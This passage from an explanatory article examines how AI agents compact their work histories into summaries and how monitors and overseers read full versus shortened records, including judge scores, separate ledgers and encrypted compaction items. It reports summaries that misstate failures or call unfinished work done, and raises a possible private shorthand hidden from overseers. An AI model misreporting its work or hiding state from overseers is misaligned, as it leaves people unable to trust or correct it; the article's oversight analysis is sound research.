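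Li and colleagues found that their agent's summaries grew longer during training, and they interpret this as a sign that it was learning to keep details it would need. But the agent's reasoning before each action also grew longer, whereas it shrank when training excluded the summary tokens. The longer summaries may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to write more. Other training signals can shorten summaries. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the signal for later actions cut their length by more than half.

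Li and colleagues also checked whether the summaries were accurate. They gave the judge, Claude Opus 5, the agent's work from before the compaction, the summary and the work that followed. It had to cite evidence for each score and assess completeness, not length. The table breaks down the overall scores reported earlier.

| Quality, scored from 0 to 5 | RL without compaction | RL with compaction |
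|---|---|---|
| Requirements and constraints | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the work | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Failures and rejected approaches | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |

All five scores were higher after training with compaction. Requirements improved most, though the summary prompt repeats the original task, which makes them easier to preserve. The record of failures, which an investigator may need most, improved by only 0.10. Li and colleagues compare two trained agents and don't score the starting model's summaries, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning made summaries more or less accurate. Training also lasted only 100 steps for this model, and a private shorthand might take longer to develop.

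The poorer summaries had three recurring faults. Some recorded that tests had failed but gave the wrong reason, some presented a temporary debugging change as the final solution, and some described the task as finished because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement. All of these would look plausible to a reader with only the summary. The harness can check for these faults during compaction, because it still has the original text. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a system called Slipstream that validates each compaction against the history it replaces.

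These results apply only to summaries written as text. Customers can't read OpenAI's encrypted compaction items or tell whether the hidden state consists of words. A model could in principle also carry its history forward as learned numbers, with no text to inspect. An overseer could still test such an item by giving it back to the model and asking which folders the user wants to keep. A correct answer would show that the information survived, but not that the agent will act on it.

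### What monitors gain and lose from a shorter record

A monitor may also have trouble reading the full history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, built a system that records every event in a permanent ledger and compiles short views of it for different readers. A language model standing in for a human observer answered monitoring questions with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.87 from the compiled view and 0.48 from the raw record, which required 14 to 15 times as many input tokens.

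This is the closest available comparison of a monitor reading a full history and one reading a shortened history, but it doesn't settle which a monitor should read. The model had to read the raw record in a single call with a limited budget, which may have put that record at a disadvantage. Answering questions about a run is also different from catching misbehavior. And the compiled view came from a separate ledger, so its accuracy is little evidence of how accurate an agent's own summaries would be.

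A separate ledger also means the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) builds such ledgers to check whether an agent's completed run followed a written policy, and distinguishes them from ledgers that an agent uses as its own memory. In the first deletion example, a separate ledger could preserve the user's message even though the agent's summary lost it. The overseer would still need the agent's working context to catch the second deletion.

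The shortened record should also keep the agent's reasoning where possible. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than those that had only its actions and outputs. A harness that deletes old reasoning to free space in the agent's context can still save it for the overseer.
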